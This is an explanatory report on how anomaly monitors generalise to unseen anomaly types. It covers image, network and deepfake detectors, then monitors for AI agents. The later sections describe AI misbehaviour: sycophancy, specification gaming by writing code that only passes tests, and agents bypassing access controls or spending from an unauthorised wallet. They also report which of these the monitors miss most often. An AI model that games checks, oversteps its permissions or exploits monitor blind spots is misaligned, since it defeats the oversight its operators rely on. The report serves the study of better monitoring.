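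Deep SAD caught NB-5ms attacks because they resemble NB-10ms, even though they hardly depart from normality as Deep SVDD measures it. This is also a counterexample to a common claim. *The Selection Rule Decides the Winner* (2026), a study of anomaly detection in graphs (networks of linked items), argues that a detector trained on one anomaly class can recognise an unseen class "only as a departure from normality".

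Resemblance may also explain a result on network attacks from Görnitz and colleagues. They disguised attacks by adding the headers of ordinary web traffic, and split the attack classes so that none appeared in both the training and test data. On the unseen classes, a detector trained only on normal traffic scored 70% on a version of AUC restricted to false positive rates below 1%. Their closed-region method separated attacks from normal traffic almost perfectly once 15% of its training data had labels. All the attacks carried the same disguise, so what the monitor learned about one class could apply to another.

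On the clothing images, Ye and colleagues used tops as the normal class and shirts as the training anomaly. Deep SAD had higher recall than the normal-only detector on pullovers (90% vs. 13%) and coats (92% vs. 14%), but lower recall on boots (29% vs. 92%) and sneakers (12% vs. 55%). Their average recall over the eight unseen classes was almost the same, at 40% and 38%, because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. The size of the losses varied between models. On boots, the supervised versions of the autoencoder still had 90% recall, compared with 98% for the original.

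### Why anomalies that resemble normal data do more harm

The losses in recall occurred when the training anomaly resembled normal data, as shirts resemble tops and the NB-10ms attack resembles normal radio use. They mostly disappeared when Ye and colleagues trained on an anomaly that was easy to tell from normal data. With sneakers as the training anomaly, Deep SAD had a recall of 99% on sandals and 80% on bags, compared with 30% and 49% for the normal-only detector. The two had nearly the same recall on shirts, trousers, dresses, pullovers and coats. Training on WB-los also left recall on the other radio attacks almost unchanged. Recall still fell in at least one case, where another supervised model trained with sneakers had a recall of 11% on trousers, compared with 32% for the normal-only detector, though its results varied widely between runs.

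Ye and colleagues suggest that anomalies close to normal data cause larger changes in the scoring function. Deep SAD's training objective, defined by Ruff and colleagues, shows how this could work. It penalises a normal case by d² and a known anomaly by 1/d², where d is the case's distance from a central point. An anomaly at a distance of 0.5 therefore adds a penalty of 4, while one at a distance of 5 adds only 0.04. Training pushes anomalies away from the centre with a strength proportional to 1/d³, so the push on the nearer anomaly is a thousand times stronger. Wideband attacks already score high under the normal-only detector, so training on them changes little. NB-10ms attacks start among the normal cases, and the network has to reorganise its features to move them away.

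That reorganisation can discard features that were useful for detecting other anomalies. To separate shirts from tops, a network has to use small differences between similar garments. If its new features depend less on overall shape, it may map a boot near the centre along with the tops. This would also explain why Deep SAD loses recall even though its normal region is a closed sphere in feature space, since the network determines whether an unfamiliar input falls inside that sphere. The explanation fits the results of Ye and colleagues but is untested, because they did not examine the features directly.

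The researchers also trained on shirts and sneakers together, in three proportions. With equal numbers of each, recall was high on most unseen classes: 90% on pullovers, 92% on sandals and 95% on boots, which the shirt-trained monitor had missed. However, recall on trousers was 5%, compared with 32% for the normal-only detector, and it was lower than that detector's in all three mixtures.

Ye and colleagues point out that trousers are relatively dissimilar to both training classes. But their similarity measure, which compares images pixel by pixel, does not fully explain the result. By that measure, boots are slightly further than trousers from their nearest training class, yet recall on boots was 95%. Pixel distance is a crude guide to what a network treats as similar, and a builder who used it to predict which unseen types the monitor would detect would have been wrong about trousers or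 boots.

### A monitor that learned a colour

*Reimagining Anomalies* (Liznerski, Varshneya and colleagues, 2024) used Colored-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in seven colours. Red digits and the digit one in any colour counted as normal, so a green seven was an anomaly. One classifier was trained on normal digits and blue anomalies only. A second was trained on the same normal digits and, instead of real anomalies, a large collection of handwritten letters in all seven colours. On test data with anomalies of every colour, the first classifier had an AUC of 75% and the second had 98%.

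The 75% AUC includes the blue anomalies, which the first classifier had trained on. Anomalies can be any of six colours. If all six were equally common and the classifier ranked the blue anomalies perfectly, its AUC on the other five colours would be about 70%.

To find out why, Liznerski and colleagues trained an image generator to alter each anomaly as little as possible until the classifier accepted it as normal. For the classifier trained on letters, the generator turned anomalies red or changed them into ones, which matches the definition of normal. For the classifier trained on blue anomalies, the generator's changes were roughly sensible only when the anomaly was blue. For example, a cyan five and a yellow eight did not become normal-looking digits. Liznerski and colleagues conclude that this classifier had learned to treat blue as the sign of an anomaly.

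Both classifiers used the same ordinary training objective, with no closed region around normal data. The letters came in every colour, which was enough to stop the second classifier from relying on blue. An open normal region is therefore a problem mainly when the training anomalies all lie on one side of normal data.

### Natural images and pretrained features

Ruff and colleagues found in 2021 that an ordinary classifier can often detect unseen types of anomaly in photographs without very varied training anomalies, contrary to what the toy examples predict. They treated one class of object from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, as normal, and trained a classifier to separate it from random photographs of other things, none of them from the classes used as anomalies in testing. With only 64 random photographs, the classifier beat the best earlier methods. With the full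 set, its average AUC was 97.7%, compared with 97.3% for a network with a spherical boundary. On a similar benchmark of small photographs, a classifier trained only to tell cars from beavers was competitive at detecting things that are not cars.

Ruff and colleagues attribute this result to the detail that photographs contain at many scales, from fine texture to overall shape, which lets a single example show many ways of being abnormal. When they blurred the 64 random photographs, performance fell sharply, and with enough blur the spherical boundary did better. On handwritten digits, which have little fine detail, the spherical boundary did better with or without blurring. But the anomalies in the photograph tests were entirely different objects, which are easier to detect than subtle defects. Ruff and colleagues recommend harder benchmarks, such as MVTec, a collection of photographs of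 manufacturing defects.

In their 2025 experiments, which included MVTec and a dataset of network attacks, Lau and colleagues trained on one anomaly type at a time. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector and equals the fraction of test cases that are anomalies for random scoring. On network traffic, an ordinary classifier did worse than random on two unseen attack types. It scored 0.345 on denial-of-service attacks, compared with 0.431 for random scoring, and 0.180 on probing attacks, compared with 0.197. The classifier apparently rated many of these attacks as more normal than ordinary traffic, just as the blood-pressure classifier was surest about the patient in danger. The paper's text and tables are inconsistent about which attack type was in the training data, but both list these two as unseen.

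Deep SAD scored 0.899 and 0.871 on the same two attack types. But on the attack that the tables list as the training anomaly, it scored 0.058, while the ordinary classifier scored 0.609. So a method that is good at finding unfamiliar anomalies can be poor at recognising the one it trained on.

The ordinary classifier did much better on unseen defects in MVTec. It scored 0.996 on bottles and 0.795 on cables, compared with 0.683 and 0.577 respectively for random scoring. One likely reason is that Lau and colleagues trained it on features from DINOv2, a large network pretrained on images, instead of on raw pixels. These features may already distinguish many kinds of defect before the classifier is trained on any labelled examples. The comparison cannot isolate this effect, because defects and network attacks differ in many other ways.

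Ye and colleagues trained small networks from scratch, with at most 20,000 normal cases and, in most tests, a single anomaly class. Their results show that training on labelled anomalies can greatly lower recall on other types. They don't measure how large this effect is for current monitors built on large language models, which are trained on text about many kinds of harm before they are trained on any labelled examples.

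## How many anomaly types a training set needs

A monitor trained on one anomaly type often misses others. Training it on more types usually helps, but the number needed varies widely. A single unrelated type can be enough to train a monitor to spot objects that don't belong in a set of photographs, while deepfake detectors were still improving at 64 types. The number depends a lot on how much training on one type helps the monitor detect others.

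### Examples, types and variety

The number of anomaly examples in a training set, the number of types and the variety of the anomalies are three different things. Variety is how much the anomalies differ from one another in the data that the monitor reads. Suppose the operators of the made-up computing cluster label 300 anomalies. If all of them are disk overloads, the operators have many examples of one type. If they label 100 overloads on each of three disk models, a detailed taxonomy might count three types, but the telemetry would look much the same for all of them. If they label 100 disk overloads, 100 network losses and 100 machine crashes, they also have three types, but with far more variety.

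The number of anomaly types in a training set and the number of examples tend to rise together, because a new type normally brings new examples. To isolate the effect of types, an experiment has to hold the number of examples fixed and test on a fixed set of types that are never used in training. Otherwise, adding a type to the training data turns some of the test anomalies from unseen to seen, and the overall score rises even if the monitor gets no better at detecting the rest.

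### From one anomaly class to five

Ruff and colleagues (2019) varied the number of anomaly classes used to train Deep SAD, the method that pushes known anomalies away from a central point. They used handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing images (Fashion-MNIST) and small colour photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10), each with ten classes. They treated one class as normal and the other nine as anomalies, then drew labelled anomalies from one, two, three or five of the nine. Labelled anomalies always made up 5% of the training data, so more classes meant fewer examples of each. The remaining training images were unlabelled, and 10% of them were anomalies. The table gives the average AUC, in percent, over 100 runs per setting.

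| Images | Method | No known classes | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Deep SAD | 86.5 | 91.2 | 92.0 | 94.7 | 97.3 |
| Digits | Ordinary classifier | – | 83.6 | 90.3 | 93.9 | 96.9 |
| Clothing | Deep SAD | 76.2 | 78.2 | 80.5 | 83.9 | 87.3 |
| Clothing | Ordinary classifier | – | 56.7 | 62.3 | 67.3 | 75.3 |
| Photographs | Deep SAD | 58.6 | 71.8 | 75.2 | 77.5 | 80.4 |
| Photographs | Ordinary classifier | – | 60.6 | 61.0 | 62.7 | 60.9 |

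Ruff and colleagues conclude that detection improves as the labelled anomalies become more diverse, and that the classifier is very sensitive to the number of anomaly classes. The classifier catches up with Deep SAD only on digits, although they conclude that it eventually does so on everything except photographs. On clothing, it gained 19 points between one class and five but was still 12 points behind.

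The test set always contained all nine anomaly classes, so the unseen share fell from 89% with one known class to 44% with five. Some of the improvement must therefore come from classes that had been added to training. The improvement on unseen classes can still be bounded, because AUC on a mixture of equally common classes is the average of the AUCs on each class. On digits, with five known classes, the average AUC on the four unseen ones was at least 93%, even if the classifier scored perfectly on the known ones. With one known class, the average on unseen classes was at most 83.6%, assuming that the classifier did no worse on the known class than on the others. Training on more classes therefore raised AUC on unseen digits by at least nine points.

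The same calculation for clothing is inconclusive. A perfect score on the five known classes would also average 75% with a score of 44% on the four unseen ones, which is worse than random scoring. The true score on the unseen classes is probably higher, but the published averages are compatible with no improvement on them.

The hidden anomalies also hurt the classifier, because it treats all unlabelled images as normal. About twice as many of its training anomalies were marked "normal" as "anomalous". In a separate test with one known class and no hidden anomalies, its AUC was 94.5% on digits and 76.8% on clothing, so removing the hidden anomalies helped about as much as labelling two more classes of digit or four more of clothing.

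Training on more anomaly types did not always make labels worthwhile. On the clothing data, isolation forest, an older method that looks for points that are easy to separate from the rest, had an AUC of 90.2% without labels. Deep SAD scored lower even with five known anomaly classes.

### More examples of one type

Ruff and colleagues also kept to a single known anomaly class and raised the share of labelled anomalies from 1% to 20% of the training data, with no hidden anomalies. For the photographs, this was an increase from about 50 labelled images to about 1,250. The classifier's AUC rose from 92.8% to 95.6% on digits, from 74.4% to 81.4% on clothing, and from 55.6% to 80.5% on photographs.

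Eight of the nine test classes were unseen throughout. Even if the classifier was perfect on the one class it knew, its average AUC on the other eight photograph classes must have been at least 78% at the end. So extra examples of one type can considerably improve detection of other types.

The gains tend to shrink quickly. Daniel, Kurutach and Tamar (2019), in *Deep Variational Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, repeated the test with variational autoencoders, which learn a probability distribution for normal data, and trained them to push known anomalies away from that distribution. On photographs, one version had an AUC of 52.7% with no labelled anomalies, 74.5% with 1% and 82.8% with 20%. The first 50 or so examples added 22 points, while the next 1,200 added eight. On clothing, the same model improved only from 90.8% to 92.1%. A builder who already has a few hundred examples of a type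 may gain little from collecting more, especially if the data is as simple as small grey images.

### Few examples, but many types

In a 2021 study by Ruff and colleagues, a classifier trained with 64 random photographs as its anomalies beat all earlier methods on a benchmark of 30 ImageNet classes. This is the best-known evidence against the need for broad training data. Each class served as normal in turn, and the other 29 served as anomalies in testing. The best earlier method used tens of thousands of random photographs and had an average AUC of 85.7%.

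The 64 photographs came from a larger version of ImageNet with about 22,000 categories, after the researchers had removed the 1,000 categories of the standard version. Nearly every photograph therefore probably showed a different type of thing. The result shows that a small number of examples can be enough when they cover many types.

A second experiment comes closer to testing the number of types. The researchers took one class of CIFAR-10 as normal and used one or more classes from CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 other classes, as training anomalies. A single class was enough for good results, as with the classifier that learned to tell cars from beavers, but performance kept improving with more classes.

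*Exposing Outlier Exposure* (Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues, 2022), an extended version of the study, concludes from this that variety matters less than one might expect and that having many examples is enough. The experiment supports the weaker claim that one class can work well. It does not separate the effect of adding types from the effect of adding examples, because each added class also brought all of its images.

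The 2021 results make it less likely that the flat line for photographs in the Deep SAD experiment is a general rule. Both studies used CIFAR-10 and ordinary classifiers. With 128 random photographs as training anomalies, the 2021 classifier was competitive with normal-only detectors that scored around 90%. The 2019 classifier scored 61%, even though it had roughly 300 labelled anomalies from five of the classes in the test. Hidden anomalies explain little of the gap, since without them the 2019 classifier still scored only 63.5% with one known class. The training procedure is a more likely cause. The 2021 study used equal numbers of normal and anomalous images in every training step and varied the images with random crops, flips and colour changes, while the 2019 study apparently did neither.

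When a training set has very few anomalies, the choice of examples also matters. Liznerski and colleagues searched for the best and worst photographs to use as the only training anomaly. On ten ImageNet classes, the ordinary classifier had an average AUC of 75.5% with the best photograph for each class and 26.3% with the worst, which is much worse than random. The worst photographs often had colours similar to the normal images, which fits Ye and colleagues' finding that anomalies close to normal data do the most harm. But the search picked photographs by their results on the test anomalies, so it can't be repeated when those anomalies are unknown. Randomly selecting a few hundred examples is safer, as about 256 were enough to beat a newer normal-only detector with an AUC of 91.6%.

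### Does fine detail explain the photograph result?

Ruff and colleagues used a blurring test to support their explanation that photographs are informative at many scales. The test has a weakness because they blurred only the 64 training anomalies and left the normal images and the test anomalies sharp. The classifier could therefore separate the training data by treating blur as the sign of an anomaly, much as another classifier learned to rely on the colour blue. That shortcut would fail on sharp test anomalies, whether or not the fine detail in the training anomalies had been informative.

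A later experiment by Liznerski and colleagues avoids this problem by filtering fine detail out of every image, in both training and testing. When they repeated the search for the best single training anomaly on the filtered images, the ordinary classifier's AUC fell only from 69.9% to 68.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 75.5% to 73.8% on the ImageNet classes. Broad shapes and colours were almost as useful as the full photograph, which makes it doubtful that fine detail is essential. However, this experiment used one carefully chosen anomaly rather than 64 random ones, and fine detail might help only with the larger set.

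Results on simpler images are consistent with the idea that rich data makes each example more informative. Ruff and colleagues found that the spherical boundary outperformed the ordinary classifier on handwritten digits, no matter how many letters of the alphabet they used as training anomalies. Liznerski and colleagues found that the classifier needed many training anomalies to do well on digits and clothing. On photographs, it outperformed the spherical boundary with only 8 to 32 random examples.

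### Subtle faults need relevant examples

Liznerski and colleagues tested how much random photographs help in training when the anomalies are less obvious than an entirely different kind of object. An ordinary classifier trained with a huge collection of these photographs averaged an AUC of 97.7% on the ImageNet classes. The average fell to 84.1% when one bird species was normal and other species were anomalies, and to 73.3% for textures such as "cracked" and "braided".

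On the manufacturing defects in MVTec, the classifier had an AUC of 66% and a model with a spherical boundary had about 70%, compared with about 99% for a specialised method. Using more random photographs made hardly any difference. The collection contained thousands of types, but pictures of cats and trucks don't teach a network to recognise a damaged screw. Adding types helps only if they differ from normal data in some of the same ways as the anomalies that occur in production.

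Detectors also need more training anomalies to perform well when the normal data is varied. Liznerski and colleagues found this for both kinds of detector when they reversed the benchmark, treating all classes but one as normal and the remaining class as the anomaly. A computing cluster that runs many kinds of job is probably closer to this version than to one in which all normal cases look alike.

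Pretraining can remove the need for training anomalies. Liznerski and colleagues used CLIP, a model trained to match 400 million images with their captions. They compared how well each test image matched "a photo of a [normal class]" and "a photo of something". This gave an AUC of 99.9% on the ImageNet classes and 97.1% on birds, without any normal or anomalous examples from the benchmark. On handwritten digits, the AUC was only 59%. CLIP's training data probably included many of the objects in the photograph tests, so "unseen" has a weaker meaning here. The method also needs a short phrase that describes the normal cases, which is easier to write for dragonflies than for a healthy server's telemetry.

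### Evidence from deepfakes

Research on detecting AI-generated images and speech allows cleaner experiments. Genuine photographs and recordings are the normal data, and each generator is an anomaly type. Researchers can generate as many examples of each type as they like, so they can vary the number of types while keeping the total number of examples fixed.

In *Community Forensics*, Park and Owens (2024) trained detectors of AI-generated images using a collection from thousands of generators. They varied how many generators the training images came from while keeping the total number of images fixed. As the number of generators rose, detection improved on every kind of test generator. All the added generators used latent diffusion, a technique that builds an image from noise in a compressed form, and many were versions of Stable Diffusion. Yet the improvement was largest on generators that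 worked differently. Types that look redundant in a taxonomy can still be useful, perhaps because their small differences stop a detector from relying on the quirks of any one type.

Park and Owens also found that adding generators with different designs improved results significantly, because a detector trained on one design only partly carries over to others. Training on thousands of generators of one design did not make up for leaving out the other designs.

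Speech deepfake detection shows a similar pattern. In *A Data-Centric Approach to Generalizable Speech Deepfake Detection*, Huang, Mao and Qian (2025) varied the number of speech generators in the training data and the number of recordings from each, then tested every detector on ten outside datasets. The best detector was trained on 2,500 recordings from each of 16 generators. That is 40,000 fakes in total, the same number the researchers had available from each generator. Extra recordings helped when there were few generators, but the benefit soon levelled off.

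Huang and colleagues then applied this to a large pool of existing datasets by capping the number of recordings for each combination of generator and source of genuine speech. Training on the full pool of 6,400 hours gave an average equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where a detector misses fakes as often as it flags genuine speech, of 3.29%. Capping each combination at 500 recordings shrank the pool to about 200 hours and lowered the error rate to 2.77%, evidently because common types no longer crowded out rarer ones.

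The choice of measure affects how useful extra types appear. In the speech experiments, adding generators strongly improved accuracy at a fixed threshold but had a less consistent effect on the equal error rate, for which the threshold can vary. So part of the gain may come from shifting the scores of fakes relative to the threshold rather than better separating them from genuine speech. A builder who sets the threshold on fresh normal data might get some of that gain without new anomaly types.

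### How quickly the returns diminish

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Deepfake Detection*, estimated how error falls as the number of types grows. They collected 102 methods of faking faces, 88 of them for training, and trained detectors on random selections of 11 to 64 methods. They repeated each selection size ten times and tested on seven datasets. With N for the number of methods, the results closely fit a power law:

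1 − AUC = 0.618 × N^(−0.375)

Under this formula, AUC is about 75% with 11 methods, 81% with 22 and 87% with 64. Each doubling of the number of methods removes about 23% of the remaining error, so halving the error takes more than six times as many methods. Wang and colleagues estimate that an AUC of 95% would need about 700 methods, though the formula as printed gives closer to 800. Both figures are far more than the 64 methods in the experiment.

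Detectors trained on more methods also had more images, because each method came with its own, but that probably doesn't explain most of the trend. When the researchers kept all 88 methods and varied the number of images, the gains gradually levelled off above ten million images, but they saw no levelling off as they added methods. The fixed-total experiment by Park and Owens also supports this conclusion.

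Varying the normal data helped even more. When Wang and colleagues took genuine faces from more datasets, each doubling of the number of datasets removed about 28% of the error. Collecting normal data from more sources is often easier than finding new anomaly types, so builders may want to try it first.

A well-designed artificial anomaly can sometimes replace a large collection of real ones. *The Alpha Blending Hypothesis* (2026) describes a deepfake detector trained on 25,000 genuine face images and an equal number of artificial fakes, made by blending altered versions of real faces. The detector had never seen a fake from a deepfake generator, but its average AUC on outside datasets was 91.3%. Many deepfake methods paste a generated face into a real picture, so many types that a taxonomy lists separately may share traces of blending. The score is not directly comparable with those of Wang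 and colleagues because the test datasets differ.

Adding more types can also fail to help. *Venus-DeFakerOne* (2026) reports adding about 14 million images from Wang and colleagues' collection to a training set of 2.3 million face images. This added many new methods as well as more examples, but AUC on deepfakes fell by 4.9% in relative terms. The collection made up 86% of the new training set, so the detector may have adapted to that collection's images at the expense of others. The speech results suggest capping or reweighting large sources in such cases.

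How much accuracy a detector loses when types are missing from training also depends on its design, so no single number of types will suit every monitor, even on the same data. *UniGADD* (2026) compares image detectors after withholding between 3 and 13 generators from training, with ten random selections for each number withheld. As that number rose from 3 to 13, accuracy on unseen generators fell by 15 points for one design and by 31 for another.

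These experiments suggest spreading a fixed labelling budget over more types, once each type has enough examples to learn from. For images and speech, a few hundred to a few thousand per type were often enough. It is less clear whether the same holds for server faults or network attacks, whose types may have much less in common than two image generators do, or for language-model monitors, which start from far broader training. A team can estimate the curve for its own monitor by training on one, two, four and eight types, with the same total number of examples each time. *D³* (2024) describes a version of this test for image detectors, with three random orders for adding generators and the same 12 unseen generators for every evaluation. With a single order, the curve could rise just because a particularly useful type came last, so repeating the test with different orders matters.

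## Monitors for language models and AI agents

A monitor for an AI system is usually a language model itself, and its broad pretraining might help it recognise misbehaviour missing from its labelled examples. Experiments published in 2026 give this idea some support, but recall varied widely between types of misbehaviour.

### Types of misbehaviour

For a chatbot or an agent, an anomaly is a response or a series of actions that breaks a rule or defeats the purpose of the task. Harmful compliance means carrying out a request the model should have refused. Sycophancy means agreeing with the user against the evidence, for example by dropping a correct answer because the user prefers a wrong one. Specification gaming means exploiting a loophole in how the work is checked, for example by writing code that returns the answers the tests expect without solving the problem. An agent in a redundant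 loop repeats steps that achieve nothing. The final result may still be correct, so a monitor that reads only the result will miss the loop.

The list keeps growing because agents keep getting new tools and tasks, and the loopholes in each are hard to foresee. By October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its own models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). In one, an agent bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, an agent made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it.

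A broad taxonomy could file both cases under "permission violations", but a training set of harmful answers and insecure code would contain nothing like them. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a 2026 catalogue, lists 24 incidents from public sources and also reports more than 100 solutions by models that it classes as cheating. It excludes tests designed to provoke misbehaviour.

### Training on some types and testing on another

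*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training a monitor on misbehaviour that is easy to collect helps it catch misbehaviour that is hard to collect. The benchmark's 3,010 test cases form 1,505 pairs, each with one misbehaving response and one benign response. Of these cases, 1,172 cover safety and permission violations, 962 cover sycophancy and bias, and 876 cover specification gaming.

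The safety cases consist of answers to harmful requests, which human raters had already compared, and synthetic programs, each with a secure and an insecure version. For the sycophancy cases, the researchers added a misleading hint to questions with known answers. They kept a case only if the model answered correctly without the hint and switched to the suggested wrong answer with it.

For specification gaming, Yang and colleagues rewrote tasks from programming, medical ethics, computer security and other fields to include a temptation, such as a system that accepts the model's own report on whether its code passed the tests. A response counted as gaming only if two reviewers agreed that it was. They used artificial temptations because it is often impossible to tell gaming from incompetence in natural failures.

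They first gave the test to 22 language models with only a prompt. Models that missed less misbehaviour tended to raise more false alarms, with a correlation of −0.54 between the two error rates. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model with 4 billion parameters, to give a yes-or-no verdict. They trained separate versions on individual kinds of misbehaviour and one on their full set of 153,581 examples.

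Training a monitor on safety violations in code cut its miss rate for that kind of violation from 59% to 0%, with a false alarm rate of 3%. The same monitor missed 86% of specification gaming in code. A monitor trained on the full set still missed 70% of specification gaming, compared with 49% for the untrained model.

The full training set apparently contains no specification gaming. Yang and colleagues call gaming "unseen" even for the monitor trained on all of it, and each subset they list consists of either safety violations or sycophancy. The unseen share for this monitor is therefore gaming's share of the benchmark's misbehaviour, 29%, and adding more of the same data would not change it.

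### A worse detector or a stricter one?

Miss rates alone do not establish Yang and colleagues' conclusion that fine-tuning generalises poorly to specification gaming. A monitor's miss rate also rises if it starts flagging fewer responses of every kind, even if it is no worse at distinguishing gaming from honest work.

The false alarm rates help distinguish between these explanations. The researchers repeated the experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model and published both error rates for every test. The table shows the results on specification gaming, which no training subset is meant to cover.

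| Training data | Code: missed | Code: false alarms | Questions: missed | Questions: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 47% | 37% | 13% |
| Safety violations in code | 90% | 1% | 56% | 0.2% |
| Harmful answers to questions | 44% | 19% | 35% | 2% |
| Sycophancy in questions | 15% | 79% | 12% | 21% |
| Sycophancy in reasoning tasks, final response only | 59% | 22% | 46% | 8% |
| Sycophancy in reasoning tasks, with the model's reasoning | 28% | 68% | 20% | 21% |
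| Full set | 78% | 0.7% | 42% | 0.9% |

On code, the untrained monitor flagged 57% of the gaming responses and 47% of the benign ones, so its flags did little to distinguish the two. After training on the full set, it flagged 22% of the gaming responses and 0.7% of the benign ones. A gaming response was then about 32 times as likely as a benign one to be flagged, up from 1.2 times.

To compare the two monitors at the same false alarm rate, suppose an operator uses the monitor trained on the full set and also flags 46% of the remaining responses at random. The false alarm rate rises to 47%, the same as for the untrained monitor, and recall on gaming rises to 58%, compared with the untrained monitor's 57%. For gaming in questions, the same calculation gives a recall of 63% for both monitors. Choosing the extra responses by score should do better than choosing them at random, unless the scores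 below the threshold are misleading. So the monitor trained on the full set is at least roughly as good at detecting gaming as the untrained one, and probably better.

If the scores follow bell curves with equal spread, a single pair of error rates also gives an estimate of AUC. With Φ as before, and Φ⁻¹ for its inverse:

AUC = Φ( ( Φ⁻¹(recall) − Φ⁻¹(false positive rate) ) / √2 )

For gaming in code, this gives an AUC of 0.57 for the untrained monitor, 0.77 after training on safety violations in code, and 0.88 after training on the full set. The 0.88 depends on a false alarm rate of 0.7%, which can represent no more than about three benign responses, but the AUC would still be 0.84 if that rate doubled. All three figures assume bell curves. Without that assumption, the result for the monitor trained only on code is unclear, because flagging extra responses at random would give it a recall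 of 52%, below the untrained monitor's 57%.

The other rows show that the choice of training data matters. Training on harmful answers transferred to gaming, an unseen type. It lowered both misses and false alarms on gaming in questions, and on gaming in code it cut false alarms by more than half with almost no change in misses. Training on sycophancy in questions gave the lowest miss rates, but mostly because the monitor flagged more of everything. Its estimated AUC on gaming in code is 0.56, no better than before training.

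Training on the full set therefore mainly made the monitor flag less readily. The same is probably true of the smaller model, whose false alarm rates also fell overall.

A monitor that raises few false alarms can still miss more misbehaviour than its builders expect. The fully trained 8-billion-parameter monitor catches 99.6% of insecure code but only 22% of gaming in code. If gaming made up 29% of an agent's misbehaviour in code and insecure code made up the rest, the monitor's overall recall would be 77%, while a test on insecure code alone would show almost 100%. The untrained monitor would also have an overall recall of 77%, but it would raise false alarms on at least 40% of benign code, compared with less than 1% for the trained monitor. Most operators would prefer the trained monitor, provided they knew its true recall.

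Researchers could measure how much of the lost recall a builder could get back by plotting recall on gaming against the false alarm rate, before and after training, using the same benign responses. The monitor would have to give each response a probability of misbehaviour instead of a verdict, which Yang and colleagues did not study. If recall after training is higher at the false alarm rate that operators accept, training has helped and the threshold is too strict for gaming. If it is lower, training has made the monitor worse at recognising gaming, and no threshold will restore the earlier recall at that false alarm rate.

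AUC alone would not be enough to evaluate these monitors. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) applied a monitor trained only on normal data to records of agents from another project. Its AUC was 0.745, but at a threshold meant to allow a 5% false-alarm rate, it detected only 4.8% of the failures.

### A new setting is not a new type

A monitor can also meet known types of misbehaviour in an unfamiliar setting. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, tested this with trajectories, the step-by-step records of an agent's reasoning, its actions and the results. Their dataset, TrajBench, has 63,484 trajectories from 13 tasks in five domains: mathematics, reasoning, programming, web navigation and embodied tasks, in which the agent acts in a physical or simulated environment. Half are normal, and the rest are split about evenly between three anomaly types:

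- task failure, where the agent reasons badly or takes a wrong action
- process inefficiency, such as a redundant loop or a detour
- unwarranted continuation, where the agent carries on although the task is impossible or already finished

Liu and colleagues made each anomaly by altering one step in a good trajectory, for example by inserting a wrong tool call or a loop. A language model then wrote the rest of the trajectory so that it followed from the error. The researchers therefore knew where every error was without labelling it by hand. Human reviewers checked 500 samples and agreed with the labelled anomaly type in 96.2% of cases and with the location in 94.5%.

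The researchers fine-tuned another 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to detect anomalies and identify the step where each one began. In one test, they left the embodied domain out of training and compared this monitor with one trained on all five domains. They scored detection with F1, which combines precision (the fraction of flagged cases that are real anomalies) with recall. A location counted as correct only if the monitor identified the exact step and described the error in words reasonably close to the reference.

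| Monitor, tested on embodied tasks | Detection (F1) | Error located |
|---|---|---|
| Not fine-tuned | 70.9 | 11.5% |
| Trained on the other four domains | 83.1 | 38.3% |
| Trained on all five domains | 83.8 | 52.5% |

Leaving out the domain barely affected detection, but the monitor located far fewer errors. Detecting an error may require less knowledge of the task than identifying the step responsible. Accurate location matters for Liu and colleagues' plan to return an agent to the point just before its error, because a wrong location would send the agent back to the wrong step.

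All three anomaly types were in the training data, so this test included no unseen types. The score of 83.1 on a new domain is no evidence that the monitor would detect a kind of misbehaviour it had never seen. Researchers could test that with TrajBench's labels by training on two of the types and testing on the third.

Another reason for caution is that the same procedure produced the anomalies in every domain. A language model rewrote the later steps of the anomalous trajectories but not those of the normal ones, so traces of its writing could help a monitor in any domain. Liu and colleagues found that models took a shortcut on a simpler measure, which required only the correct step number. Models scored up to about 71.5% on it, but they often guessed the step without identifying the error, so the researchers introduced the stricter measure.

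*AutoMonitor-Bench* separates type from setting less cleanly. The insecure programs for training and testing came from similar synthetic collections, while the gaming cases came from other benchmarks. Testing a monitor on gaming instead of insecure code therefore changes the data source as well as the type, which probably accounts for some of the difference in miss rates.

The benchmark's categories are also broad. Harmful answers and insecure code both count as safety violations, but training on either one lowered recall on the other. The untrained 8-billion-parameter monitor missed 17% of harmful answers, and after training on insecure code it missed 34%. Training on harmful answers raised misses on insecure code from 15% to 36%. False alarms fell in both cases, so part of the increase in misses again comes from a stricter threshold. Still, someone who knew only that the training data included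 "safety violations" would have expected fewer misses.

A monitor can also fail when the monitored model changes, even if the failure types stay the same. Dubey fitted a monitor to normal runs of an agent built on one language model, then applied it to an agent built on another, with the same tasks and injected failures. The AUC was 0.527, close to random scoring, and the monitor raised false alarms on 75% of normal runs. Refitting the monitor to normal runs of the new agent raised the AUC to 0.885.

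Some monitors can avoid this refitting. Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *LEMON*, built one that reads a language model's attention maps, which record how much each token draws on the tokens before it. Different models use their attention components for different purposes, so they designed the monitor to work regardless of the components' order. They trained it on labelled data from some models and applied it to others without further training. Across 16 language models and six datasets, its AUC was up to 14 points higher than the best alternative's. The tests covered invented facts and jailbreaks, and the training data included labelled examples of both, so the tests do not measure detection of unseen types either.

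### Do prompted models avoid the problem?

A prompted model avoids the side effects of fine-tuning, but its recall still varies between anomaly types. The table gives results from Yang and colleagues for four models that received a short prompt asking whether a response contained misbehaviour. Each cell gives the miss rate, then the false alarm rate.

| Model | Safety violations | Sycophancy | Specification gaming |
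|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 49% / 29% | 29% / 25% | 18% / 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1% / 47% | 33% / 21% | 10% / 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6% / 40% | 24% / 18% | 21% / 55% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14% / 52% | 49% / 14% | 38% / 47% |

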